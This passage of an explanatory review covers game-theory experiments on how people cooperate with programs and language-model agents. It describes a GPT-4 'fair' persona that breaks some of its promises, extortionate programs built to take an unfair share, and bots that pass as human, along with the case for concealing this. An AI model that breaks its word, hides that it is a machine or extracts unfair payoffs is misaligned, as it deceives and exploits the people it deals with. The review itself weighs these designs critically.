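| Last round | Program's chance of cooperating next | Expected change in its cooperation | (Program's payoff − 10)/3 − (person's payoff − 10) |
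|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69.2% | −0.308 | −13.3 |
| Only the person defected | 0% | −1 | −43.3 |
| Only the program defected | 53.8% | +0.538 | +23.3 |
| Both defected | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives the program's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In a long game these changes must average zero, since otherwise the program's rate of cooperation would keep rising or falling. The designer has chosen the probabilities so that each number in the third column is 3/130 of the number in the fourth. The fourth column must therefore also average zero, so the enforced relation holds, and the person earns one cent above 10 for every three cents above 10 that the program earns.

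If a person always cooperates with the extortionate program, it cooperates in about 64% of rounds, and she earns 19 cents a round while it earns 37. If she always defects, she earns only 10 cents a round. A person who cares only about money should therefore cooperate despite the extortion.

The strongly generous program has the same s but sets l at 30 cents. If she always cooperates with it, both players get 30 cents. If she always defects, she gets about 22 cents and the program gets about 7. Even this program cooperates conditionally, because it cooperates only 18% of the time after a round in which a person exploits it.

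### Extortion and generosity against people

Hilbe and colleagues had 60 biology students in Germany play 60 rounds each against an extortionate or a generous program. The instructions did not say whether the partner was a person or a computer. The students sat behind partitions in sessions of six, so many probably assumed they were playing one another.

The extortionate programs beat every one of their partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones. Their cooperation with generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, while their cooperation with extortionate programs barely changed. By the end, a third of the students facing an extortionate program had stopped cooperating altogether, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous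 program.

Refusing to cooperate cost the students money. When a student facing the strongly extortionate program cooperated 10 percentage points less often, she lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Some may have been copying their partner, since they cooperated 81% of the time after the partner had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports a similar result between people. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less than generous ones, unless they received a €10 bonus for outdoing their partner.

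This looks like good news for fair-minded design, but it may not hold when people know they are facing a machine. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students. They varied the length of the game, 60 rounds or 500, and whether students knew that the partner was a computer. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested language-model agents.)

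Among students who did not know, the generous program earned more over both 60 and 500 rounds. Among those who did know, the two programs did equally well over 60 rounds, but the extortioner earned more over 500, averaging 2.94 points a round to the generous program's 2.26. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Students cooperated with both programs at about the same rate, 68% and 65%. The enforced relation implies that they earned about 1.65 points a round from the extortioner and 2.75 from the generous program.

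Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine. Students who knew they were playing a computer were more likely to cooperate after it defected than students who didn't know. This fits people's weaker emotional reactions to machines. Over enough rounds, people seem to accept the payoff the machine leaves them.

A company could therefore profit by using machines that insist on more than a fair share, at least with customers who deal with them often. Conditional cooperation protects the machine's owner, but nothing in the method stops the owner from demanding more than that protection requires. The generous program's patience also lowered its score, because students who knew that it was a computer still defected in over a third of rounds, even though they lost money by doing so.

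### Three personas for a language model

In both of these experiments the same partners met many times. Wang and colleagues tested whether a machine's disposition affects people even when it can't reward or punish them later. They recruited 1,152 students in the Chinese cities of Kunming, Xi'an and Taiyuan, who played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner. Before each choice, each player sent two messages to the other.

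The partners were either other students or agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each agent's prompt included a few lines of instructions to help its partner (cooperative), to value fairness but put itself slightly first (fair), or to care only about its own payoff (selfish). No prompt mentioned keeping or breaking promises.

Half of the students knew whether their partner was a human or an "intelligent machine". There were 144 students for each kind of partner, and only the fair agents drew about as much cooperation as humans did. The detailed figures are in an earlier version of the paper, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024).

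| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the student broke | Agreements the partner broke | Students' cooperation, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | −3.8 points (d = −0.11) |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | −16.9 points (d = −0.52) |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | −26.5 points (d = −0.97) |

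The 3.8-point gap for fair agents is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a true gap of up to 13 points. Students also broke a larger share of their agreements with fair agents than with humans. They cooperated about as often with fair agents as with humans overall because the fair agents secured more agreements. Multiplying the columns shows that students made and kept an agreement in about 41% of rounds with humans, 38% with fair agents and 26% with cooperative ones.

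Mutual cooperation gave each player 70 points and mutual defection gave each 40, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 80 and left the other with 10. Defecting against an agent certain to cooperate therefore gained a student only 10 points and reduced the agent's payoff by 60. A student who valued the agent's points at more than one sixth of their own would have cooperated, yet most students still broke their word to the cooperative agents.

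Self-interest can't explain why students treated the fair agents better. With these payoffs, a student who thinks her partner will cooperate with probability q gains 30 − 20q points by defecting. That is 10 points if she is certain her partner will cooperate and 12 if she thinks it 90% likely. Students therefore had slightly more to gain by defecting against a slightly unreliable partner, but they did so less often.

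### Trusted most, respected least

After the games, students rated their partners on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated cooperative agents highest for trustworthiness, at 2.4 on average, ahead of fair agents at 1.5 and humans at −0.6. But they rated cooperative agents lowest for intelligence, at −0.1, behind fair agents at 0.5 and selfish agents and humans at 0.6 each. Students took advantage of the agents they trusted most, so exploitation is a much more plausible explanation than mistrust.

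Higher ratings of intelligence also went with more cooperation across the three kinds of agent. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for the other ratings, trustworthiness was not associated with cooperation across the three kinds, although it was between humans. Agents that broke promises more often seemed slightly more intelligent (a correlation of 0.11).

The best predictor of a student's cooperation was her belief about how often other students cooperated. Wang and colleagues measured these beliefs by paying a bonus for correct guesses. Students who had met fair agents guessed highest, higher even than those who had met humans. Among students who had met cooperative agents, some expected others to cooperate with the agents in return and some expected others to exploit them.

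Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents established a norm of cooperation. If so, the norm rested partly on the mistaken belief that students cooperated more with fair agents than with humans. The guesses also came after the games, and people who have cooperated may assume that others did the same, so cooperating may have led to the belief rather than resulted from it.

In the same study, human cooperation first increased and then fell as an agent's rate of broken promises rose from zero. But the curve combines all three personas, and it largely reflects the differences between them, since the cooperative agents kept every promise, the fair ones broke about a tenth and the selfish ones broke most. It can't show that breaking a promise makes people more cooperative, because the personas may also have differed in what they wrote, how they argued and how firmly they defended their own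 interests.

Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational and warn against generalising from a sample of mainly Chinese university students. They add that the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out much of real life and that three personas don't cover every way an agent might behave. They hypothesise that fair agents appeal to strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate without selfish reasons but to stop when others don't respond in kind. Testing this properly would mean asking people in each round what they expect their partner to do, as Karpus and colleagues did.

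The difference between fair and cooperative agents could also partly be a difference between the students who met them. Among students who knew what their partner was, those who met fair agents were all in Xi'an, while those who met humans, cooperative agents or selfish agents were all in Kunming. One of the two fair-agent groups was older than the rest, with an average age of 25.

The other half of the students knew only that their partner might be a human or a machine. They cooperated with cooperative agents just 6 points less than with humans and 4 points less than with fair agents, and neither gap was significant after correcting for testing several pairs at once. Wang and colleagues say the key results were unchanged, but fair agents clearly drew more cooperation than cooperative agents only when students knew they were dealing with a machine.

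### Does fairness require broken promises?

The fair agents looked after their own interests and sometimes broke their word. A designer could separate these two behaviors, but no group of students met a fair agent that kept every promise. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the broken promises helped, made no difference, or did harm that the agents' other qualities outweighed.

The fair agents were unusually honest by human standards. When a student kept her side of an agreement, her partner had broken it about 10% of the time if the partner was a fair agent, compared with 45% if it was another student. If people cooperate more with fair agents than with perfectly obliging ones, both sides might do better with the fair agents.

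But a person who had kept her word got 10 points instead of 70 when a fair agent let her down. A company that deployed such an agent would be choosing in advance to break a share of its promises to thousands of people, which is harder to excuse than one person's lapse. People who discovered this might also stop believing machines that do keep their promises, and conversation would then be much less useful for arranging cooperation.

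A machine can withhold cooperation without deceiving anyone. The fair agents broke agreements mostly because they feared a loss or an unequal result, and an agent with such doubts could state them in its second message instead of agreeing. It could say that it will defect unless it hears something more convincing, or decline to promise at all. A machine that plays tit-for-tat can go further and announce its whole rule in advance, which makes the rule more effective. In a single anonymous round, an honest refusal may secure fewer agreements than a promise the agent might break. An experiment with a fair persona that keeps its promises could measure the difference, which is worth knowing before anyone treats broken promises as part of good design.

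### Samaritans, discriminators and imitation

A machine's conduct may affect how people treat one another, as well as how they treat the machine, if people copy what they see. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023), which came out of a short research workshop, models this using evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour spreads through a population by imitation.

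Their population mixes people with AI agents, and everyone plays one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the simplest version, a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b. Each person is either a cooperator or a defector at any moment. A Samaritan AI always cooperates. A Discriminatory AI cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, and in the main model it always recognises which type it faces before it acts.

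From time to time a person compares her earnings with somebody else's and may switch to that player's behaviour. The probability that player A copies player B is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where f_A and f_B are their earnings and β is the intensity of selection. When β is zero, people copy others on the toss of a coin, whatever anyone earns. When it is high, they almost always copy those who earn more and almost never those who earn less. The AI agents never change.

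Samaritans help cooperators and defectors alike, so a human cooperator still earns c less than a defector. But Samaritans always cooperate, which gives people an example to copy. Discriminatory agents help only cooperators, which raises a cooperator's earnings relative to a defector's. However, a defector who looks at one sees it defecting against her, so she has no cooperation to copy.

In the equations for a very large population, everyone ends up cooperating once Samaritans make up more than 1 − e^(−βc) of the population. If Discriminatory agents make up a share α instead, a cooperator earns αb − c more than a defector, so cooperation spreads once α exceeds c/b. For c = 1 and b = 2, the thresholds are as follows.

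| Intensity of selection (β) | Chance of copying someone who earns 1 less | Share of Samaritans needed | Share of Discriminatory agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 63.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 50% |

A modest number of Samaritans is enough to spread cooperation when people pay little attention to earnings. When people follow earnings closely, hardly anyone copies a Samaritan who is visibly earning less than the defectors around it, and only a change in the payoffs can make the population cooperate. Booker and colleagues found the same pattern in populations of 100 people. In their simulations on networks, where players meet only their neighbours, Samaritans also did well when players paid little attention to earnings, but barely prevented complete defection when players followed earnings closely.

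They describe the low-intensity case as a slow-moving society, where people view change with caution, and the high-intensity case as a fast-moving one. These labels are loose, because β in the equation measures how far earnings guide imitation. People with a low β may still change their behaviour often, but without much regard to what it earns them.

The model also leaves out most of what the experiments have found, including that people feel less guilty about defecting against a machine. In the main version, people copy a machine as readily as a person, though Booker and colleagues note that the two rates could differ. If people regard a Samaritan's kindness as mere programming, they may not follow its example at all, and the 9.5% threshold would be far too low. Recognition is another weak point, because a Discriminatory agent that misreads people will punish some cooperators and reward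 some defectors.

The model measures only how much people cooperate under each design, not what Samaritans lose to defectors. A firm that had to bear those losses would have reason to choose discriminating agents even in a population where Samaritans would do more good. Booker and colleagues propose combining the two designs in an agent that helps freely where people respond well to kindness and becomes selective where they don't. They call for large experiments in several countries to find out which people respond well.

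## Repeated play, conversation and disclosure that the partner is a machine

A machine that cooperates only under certain conditions can deter exploitation only if the person playing with it knows those conditions. She may learn them over many rounds, or the machine may tell her. Experimenters have tried both, sometimes disclosing that the partner was a machine and sometimes hiding it. Their results conflict on whether people cooperate less with machines, and these differences in design may explain much of the disagreement.

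### A program that announces its plans

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, wanted a program that could cooperate with people in almost any repeated game. They first compared 25 existing algorithms. Only one, S++, was a top performer on all six of their measures, in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ soon learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but when it played with people in four games of at least 50 rounds, the two players reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either.

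S++ has a collection of simpler strategies, called experts, and repeatedly chooses which one to follow. To create most of them, it looks for joint plans that maximise

ω × (its own payoff) + (1 − ω) × (its partner's payoff)

for several values of ω between 0 and 1. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma mutual cooperation pays 3 points each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. When ω is 0.5, the best plan is mutual cooperation. When ω is 0.9, the best plan is for the program to defect while its partner cooperates, and when ω is 0.1, it is the reverse. The program can also alternate between two plans, which gives it more compromises to offer.

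It keeps five plans and turns each into two experts. One follows the plan and never punishes a partner who doesn't. The other punishes a partner who departs from the plan by keeping her payoffs as low as it can until she has earned less than she would have by following the plan. Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent works in much the same way. There are also three other experts, including one that learns the most profitable response to whatever the partner does.

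To choose among the experts, S++ keeps an aspiration level, which is its estimate of the average payoff it can achieve. It considers only experts that could earn at least that much, follows one of them for m rounds, and then calculates

new aspiration = λ^m × old aspiration + (1 − λ^m) × R

where R is its average payoff in those rounds and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it adjusts. If λ^m is 0.9 and the program aspired to 3 points a round but earned 1, its aspiration falls to 2.8. After enough disappointments, it will settle for less than mutual cooperation.

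Crandall and colleagues then created S# (pronounced "S sharp"), a version of S++ that can talk. At the start of each round, the players could send each other messages from a fixed list. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because they don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding. Because each expert has a simple purpose, S# can express its current plan in these messages. It proposes a plan, threatens to punish departures from it, praises a partner who keeps to it, and tells her when it is punishing her and when it has forgiven her.

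S# also uses its partner's proposals when choosing an expert. If her plan could meet its aspiration, it chooses only among experts that fit the plan. A partner could exploit this by proposing cooperation every round and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to proposals from someone who doesn't follow through on them. It also stops sending messages when she repeatedly ignores the plans it proposes.

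In the last of three studies, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a third game with one another and with the program S#. Cheap talk doubled the proportion of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether the partner was a person or S#. S# sent more threats and hostile messages and less praise than people did, but participants rated its messages about as useful as a human partner's.

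Pairs of S# programs cooperated more than pairs that included a person. Many people stopped cooperating after they had started, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of programs if they had kept their promises and continued to cooperate once they had started.

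S# isn't benevolent, because it chooses experts by what it can earn for itself. Against somebody who always cooperates, one of its experts soon learns to defect every time. The experiment therefore shows that a self-interested machine can get people to cooperate by saying what it will do and then doing it. It doesn't show how people treat a partner they know is a machine, because the screen hid the partner's identity and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person.

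The program seems to need to talk to succeed with people. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study of the same algorithm, notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't communicate verbally, although it does much better with machines like itself.

### The same program under true and false labels

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of knowing that a partner is a machine by varying the partner and the label separately. The 698 participants, recruited online, each played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner. Of the 350 who played with a human, 170 knew this and 180 were misled into thinking they faced a bot. Of the 348 who played with a bot, 188 knew this and 160 believed they faced a human. The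 bot ran on the S++ algorithm, so it could show its intentions only through its choices.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, averaged over whether the partner was labeled a bot or a human. Cooperation between humans declined over the 50 rounds, while cooperation with bots stayed steady. But people cooperated less with any partner they took for a bot, and disclosing that a partner was a bot lowered cooperation with it by about 10 percentage points. People cooperated more with a bot that passed as human than with a human. They cooperated less with a disclosed bot than with a human for most of the game, and the gap closed only because cooperation between humans had fallen so far.

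Labelling the partner a bot made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second and third, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, whether it had cooperated or defected so far. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this prejudice, but they did not ask participants what they expected, so we can't tell from the data whether people mistrusted the supposed bots or were exploiting them.

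Part of the 10-point loss may also come from the way the program adapts over a long game, which can amplify people's small initial reluctance to cooperate. S++ started with an aspiration level of 3 points a round, the payoff from mutual cooperation in this game. That level fell as people defected, and fell further when they knew they were playing a bot. With a lower aspiration level, the program pursues mutual cooperation less persistently, which gives people less reason to cooperate with it.

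The experimenters also tried a remedy that involved no deception. They told another 190 people that they were facing a bot, and that the data suggested people do better if they treat it like a human. These participants behaved essentially the same as those who had received no advice. The advice may have failed because it gave them no reason to believe it. It didn't mention that the bot rewarded cooperation and punished long spells of defection, which is why people did better when they treated it well.

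### Honest labels without conversation

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, truthfully told all participants what kind of partner they faced. The 1,847 people, again recruited online, each played ten repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with a new partner in each. In each round, both players earned 90 points if they both cooperated and 40 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator earned nothing. After every round, the game had a 40%, 55% or 85% chance of continuing, depending on the group.

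Some participants played with humans. Others played with an algorithm that imitated the choices of those human players, or with one trained against the imitator to maximise its own payoff. Participants knew which kind of partner they had.

When the chance of another round was 85%, people cooperated in the first round of about 77% of games with humans, 65% with the imitator and 57% with the payoff maximiser. The imitator was designed to play as humans did, so the gap between the first two figures comes mainly from labelling the partner a machine. The payoff maximiser cooperated in the first round of all these games, which people could have noticed after a few games. They still cooperated with it less than with humans, who did not always cooperate in the first round.

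The payoffs suggest that people took advantage of the payoff maximiser. They averaged 87 points a round against it, while it averaged only 56. The two players' payoffs differ only when one defects against the other, and then by 120 points, so an average gap of 31 points means that people exploited the algorithm in at least a quarter of rounds. They may not have felt bad about this, because the instructions didn't mention anyone who would receive its earnings, and a partner introduced as a profit maximiser is unlikely to arouse sympathy.

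Repeated play therefore doesn't remove the machine penalty by itself, even when the game is expected to last long enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Participants also cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans in the repeated games run by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues.

At the two lower probabilities, the payoff maximiser never opened by cooperating, and people did so in only about a tenth of games. Its behaviour fits a threshold that economists use to predict when cooperation becomes likely. With T, R, P and S for the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker payoffs, the threshold is

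δ* = (T − R + P − S) / (T − S)

which is 70/120, or about 0.58, in this game. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation at lower probabilities than this, but δ* also allows for the risk of being the only one to cooperate. The algorithm had never received any instruction in this theory. It had learned from experience that opening with cooperation paid above the threshold and not below it.

### Talking to a disclosed language model

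*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) added free conversation. Between March and June 2026, 234 people at two British university laboratories each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Three groups knew that their partner was an AI chatbot powered by a large language model. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and started each game with no memory of earlier ones. The fourth group played with other participants.

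In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. The chance of another round was always 80%, so a game lasted five rounds on average. This chance was above the threshold δ*, which is 0.65 here, so the conditions favoured cooperation. The experimenters paid each person £5 for taking part, plus 8 pence a point for one randomly chosen game.

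One group couldn't communicate with the AI. Another chatted with it only before the first round of each game, and a third chatted with it before every round. The people who played with one another also chatted before every round. Joint cooperation, in the second-to-last column, is the share of rounds in which both players cooperated.

| Partner and conversation | Participants | Participants' cooperation | Joint cooperation | Laboratory |
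|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 48.9% | 45.3% | Birmingham |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 84.1% | 81.2% | Lancaster |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 84.7% | 83.2% | Lancaster |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76.3% | 69.0% | Birmingham |

A single chat was associated with a 35-percentage-point increase in cooperation, and further chats added less than one point. Among people who could chat before every round, cooperation was 8.4 points higher with the AI than with a human, so there was no sign that people cooperated less with a machine. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

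The gap in joint cooperation is larger, at 14 points, partly because this measure also depends on the partner's choices. When the AI nearly always cooperates, joint cooperation almost equals the person's own cooperation rate, but when both players are human, either can prevent it by defecting. The participants' own cooperation rate is therefore a better measure of how they treated their partner.

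When cooperation broke down, the human had usually defected first. At least one player defected in 64% of games without chat, 27% of those with a single chat and 32% of those with a chat before every round. Among the games with a defection, the human defected first in 99.6%, 81.5% and 95.0%, respectively. The AI cooperated in the first round of about 90% of games or more in every condition. Once a person had defected, though, the AI punished them for longer than people punished each other or the AI. Without chat, its punishment lasted 2.4 rounds on average and often continued until the game ended.

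### What people learned from the conversation

GPT-5.2 set out a rule for the coming rounds, most often tit-for-tat, in 98% of the chats held before a game, and in more than 95% it threatened to punish defection. People set out a rule in 21% of those chats and in only 3% of the chats held before every round. When people chatted with each other, the typical contribution was two words long.

A selfish person has good reason to cooperate with a partner who plays tit-for-tat. Over five rounds, the expected length of a game, always cooperating earns 150 points, while always defecting earns 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four). In the group without chat, the 40% of people whom Anwar and Georgalos classed as constant defectors were therefore giving up money.

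She doesn't need to be confident that the machine will reciprocate. Suppose she thinks it will reciprocate with probability p and otherwise will always defect. If she opens by cooperating and switches to defection if the machine defects, she can expect 150p + 68(1 − p) points. If she always defects, she can expect 105p + 85(1 − p). Opening with cooperation has the higher expected score when p exceeds 17/62, or about 27%.

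If she believed instead that the machine would cooperate whatever she did, she would earn 185 points by always defecting and 150 by cooperating. Learning that a machine is kind therefore gives a selfish person a reason to defect, while learning that it retaliates gives her a reason to cooperate. The chats conveyed that the machine was ready to cooperate but also ready to stop, which may be why they worked so well and why a second chat added so little.

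People without chat had to discover the AI's rule by playing. They seem to have learned some of it, since joint cooperation in that group rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, but this was still far below the level in the groups with chat from the start. The rule is hard to learn through play because someone who defects from the first round never sees how the machine would have treated a cooperator.

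Anwar and Georgalos also report that speakers kept 94% to 98% of their conditional promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. In their abstract, they attribute this to the participants, but the breakdown by speaker shows that the AI made nearly all of these promises and threats, including about 544 of the 558 threats in the chats before every round. The result therefore mainly describes GPT-5.2 and gives little evidence that people keep promises to machines.

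The unfulfilled threats were not all bluffs, either. The measure counts a threat as unfulfilled if the speaker's partner had defected in the previous round and the speaker then cooperated. A machine that forgave one defection while warning against the next would be counted, even though it might have carried out the warning.

### Did people cooperate with the AI unconditionally?

To find out what rules people were following, Anwar and Georgalos assumed that each person used one of six strategies and occasionally made a mistake. If the chance of a mistake in each round is γ, a person using a strategy would depart from it in a particular k of n rounds with probability (1 − γ)^(n − k) × γ^k. They then looked for the mixture of strategies and the value of γ that made everyone's choices most likely.

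| Estimated strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two other conditional strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that when people can chat before every round, they tend to reciprocate with a human but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. That would reverse algorithm exploitation, but only 40% of the people paired with the AI cooperated unconditionally, and the last two rows show that over half used strategies that respond to defection. The difference in unconditional cooperation between the AI and the human partner (40% against 15%) also falls short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.062). The difference in tit-for-tat is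 much clearer (p = 0.001).

The method also distinguishes strategies poorly when everybody cooperates, because someone who would always cooperate, someone playing tit-for-tat and someone playing grim trigger all make the same choices until a player defects. Only 16% of rounds in the group that chatted with the AI before every round came after a defection, compared with 28.5% among the human pairs. The AI rarely defected first, so people had few chances to show whether they would tolerate a defection. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge this, and describe the estimates as play consistent with a strategy, not as proof of the rule behind it.

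### How far the comparison can go

The table of cooperation rates shows a serious weakness in the design. The experimenters ran out of participants at Lancaster, so they tested the other two groups at Birmingham. Both main comparisons, between chat and no chat and between AI and human, therefore also compare students at different universities. The laboratories recruited in the same way and used the same software, and Anwar and Georgalos expect that the location made no difference.

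But if Lancaster students were 8 points more cooperative than Birmingham students with any partner, that alone would explain the AI's advantage over a human. A difference between the students would have to be 35 points to explain the effect of chat, which is hard to believe. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that conversation raises cooperation with an AI than that people cooperate as readily with an AI as with a human.

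People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI in each round, but only 40 seconds with another person. The extra time was meant to cover delays in the software, but it may have given people longer to reach an understanding.

There was also no group in which people played with one another without chatting. Anwar and Georgalos write that the machine penalty disappears with communication, but without such a group their data can't show that there was a penalty to remove. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) found only 26% cooperation between human pairs without chat. That experiment randomly misreported a tenth of the players' choices, which makes cooperation riskier, so the low figure is not good evidence that people prefer the AI without chat. Anwar and Georgalos rightly decline to compare the levels.

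The results of Blonski and colleagues suggest what the missing group might have done. Without chat, people facing GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of 58% of games. Blonski and colleagues found a similar rate, 57%, with the payoff maximiser when another round was 85% likely, compared with 77% with human partners. The payoffs and participants differed between the studies, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is compatible with people cooperating substantially less with a machine than with a person when they could not chat, and with conversation removing that difference.

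### Why findings on the machine penalty differ

Other recent experiments have found that people cooperate less with machines even when they can communicate first. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025), in *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, had 100 people play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a human, a simple bot and a GPT model. Another 192 people played a single round against a human or a language model, and half of them could communicate first. Cooperation was 10 to 15 percentage points lower with language models than with humans. Communication made people 88% more likely to cooperate with either kind of partner, so the gap remained.

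The table lists the experiments that allow a comparison with human partners. The difference shown for Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues is between the same bot with a true label and with a false one. For Blonski and colleagues, it is the difference in first-round cooperation when another round was 85% likely.

| Experiment | Rounds with one partner | Conversation | Cooperation compared with a human partner |
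|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | None | −13 points |
| Niszczota and colleagues | 1 or 30 | For half of those playing one round | −10 to −15 points |
| Wang and colleagues, cooperative agent | 1 | Two messages each | −17 points |
| Wang and colleagues, fair agent | 1 | Two messages each | −4 points, not significant |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | At least 50 | None | About −10 points |
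| Blonski and colleagues, imitator | 85% chance of another | None | −11 points |
| Blonski and colleagues, payoff maximiser | 85% chance of another | None | −20 points |
| Anwar and Georgalos | 80% chance of another | Before every round | +8 points, borderline |

People still cooperated less with machines than with humans when they played repeatedly without conversation. They also did so when they could talk but played only one round, except with the fair agents. Only Anwar and Georgalos combined free conversation with repeated play, and their machine could both announce that it would retaliate and do so. In a single round, a machine can promise to cooperate but can't threaten to do anything afterwards. In a repeated game without conversation, it can retaliate, but people find out only by provoking it.

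On this account, the results don't contradict each other. Guilt motivates much of the cooperation in a one-shot game, and many people feel less of it towards machines. In a repeated game with a partner known to retaliate, self-interest can motivate cooperation instead, whether the partner is a person or a machine. People could feel no more considerate towards GPT-5.2 than towards the AI in the Trust game and still cooperate with it in 85% of rounds.

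An older experiment on conversation fits this account. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports that when a partner proposed cooperation and kept its word over repeated trials, about 60% to 80% of participants committed to cooperating and then did so. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or an AI.

Other differences could matter just as much. The machines range from simple learning programs to GPT-5.2. The participants include online workers in 2019 and British students in 2026, who have had years to get used to chatbots. A student who talks to a language model every day may have a better idea of how it will respond to being cheated.

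Results from longer games and from a wider range of games are also mixed. Anwar and Georgalos cite two studies of repeated play. Jiang, Wang and Hui (2025) found broadly cooperative play between people and language models in games with a fixed number of rounds, and Werner (2026) found that repetition substantially changes how people and AI play together. Petrova describes experiments by Fabian Dvorak and colleagues in which more than 3,000 people played five different games. People cooperated less when they knew an AI was involved, but the AI in those experiments was deciding on behalf of another person.

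An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people in the same laboratory to a human or an AI partner, with or without conversation. A fifth group could read one sentence stating the AI's rule and then play in silence. If this group cooperated as much as the people who chatted with the AI, conversation would help because of the information it gives about retaliation. If they cooperated less, something else about the exchange must matter, such as the feeling of having made an agreement.

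### The case for and against concealment

If people cooperate less once they know their partner is a machine, its maker may be tempted not to tell them. Google's Duplex, an assistant that books restaurant tables by telephone, drew sharp criticism because it imitated human hesitations well enough to pass for a person. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues take the case for concealment seriously. People who cooperated more in their experiment also tended to earn more, with both bots and humans, so people may gain from being deceived. A 10-percentage-point loss in cooperation would also affect many interactions if a bot deals with thousands of people a day.

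Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that only the people who deal with the machines could decide whether to let them pass as human, because deciding for them would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a machine can't ask someone for permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy that let machines deceive them in certain situations. The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a screen, where the jury agrees not to know who is playing because it expects to make better choices that way.

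The comparison with blind auditions is weaker than it looks, as they partly concede. The screen protects musicians from unfair treatment, but nobody owes a machine that kind of fairness. The jury also knows that it lacks information, while someone who takes Duplex for a person has a false belief. *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), an early version of the study by Wang and colleagues, describes concealing a machine's nature as ethically questionable and explores ways to avoid it.

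Concealment could also harm dealings between people. Once everybody knows that machines may pass as human, they may suspect that anyone on the telephone is a machine. Participants in the experiment also cooperated less with real people whom they took for bots. A policy of concealment that improved cooperation with machines might therefore reduce cooperation between humans, and harm people who never agreed to the policy.

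The benefit of concealment may also be smaller than the 10-point figure, which comes from a bot that couldn't speak and whose human partners had to guess how it would react. The disclosed AI in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment could explain itself, and people cooperated with it at least as much as with each other. The two laboratories differed, but a designer who wants more cooperation could first try disclosing that the partner is a machine and letting it explain itself.

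In some places, the law limits the choice of whether to disclose that a partner is a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. A California law passed in 2018 prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

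These duties cover only disclosure that the partner is a machine. A company can comply with them and still leave people to guess whether the machine will cooperate, how it will respond to defection and who loses money if they exploit it. Its machine is then in the same position as the silent bot that lost 10 points.

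## Cooperative machines in groups of people

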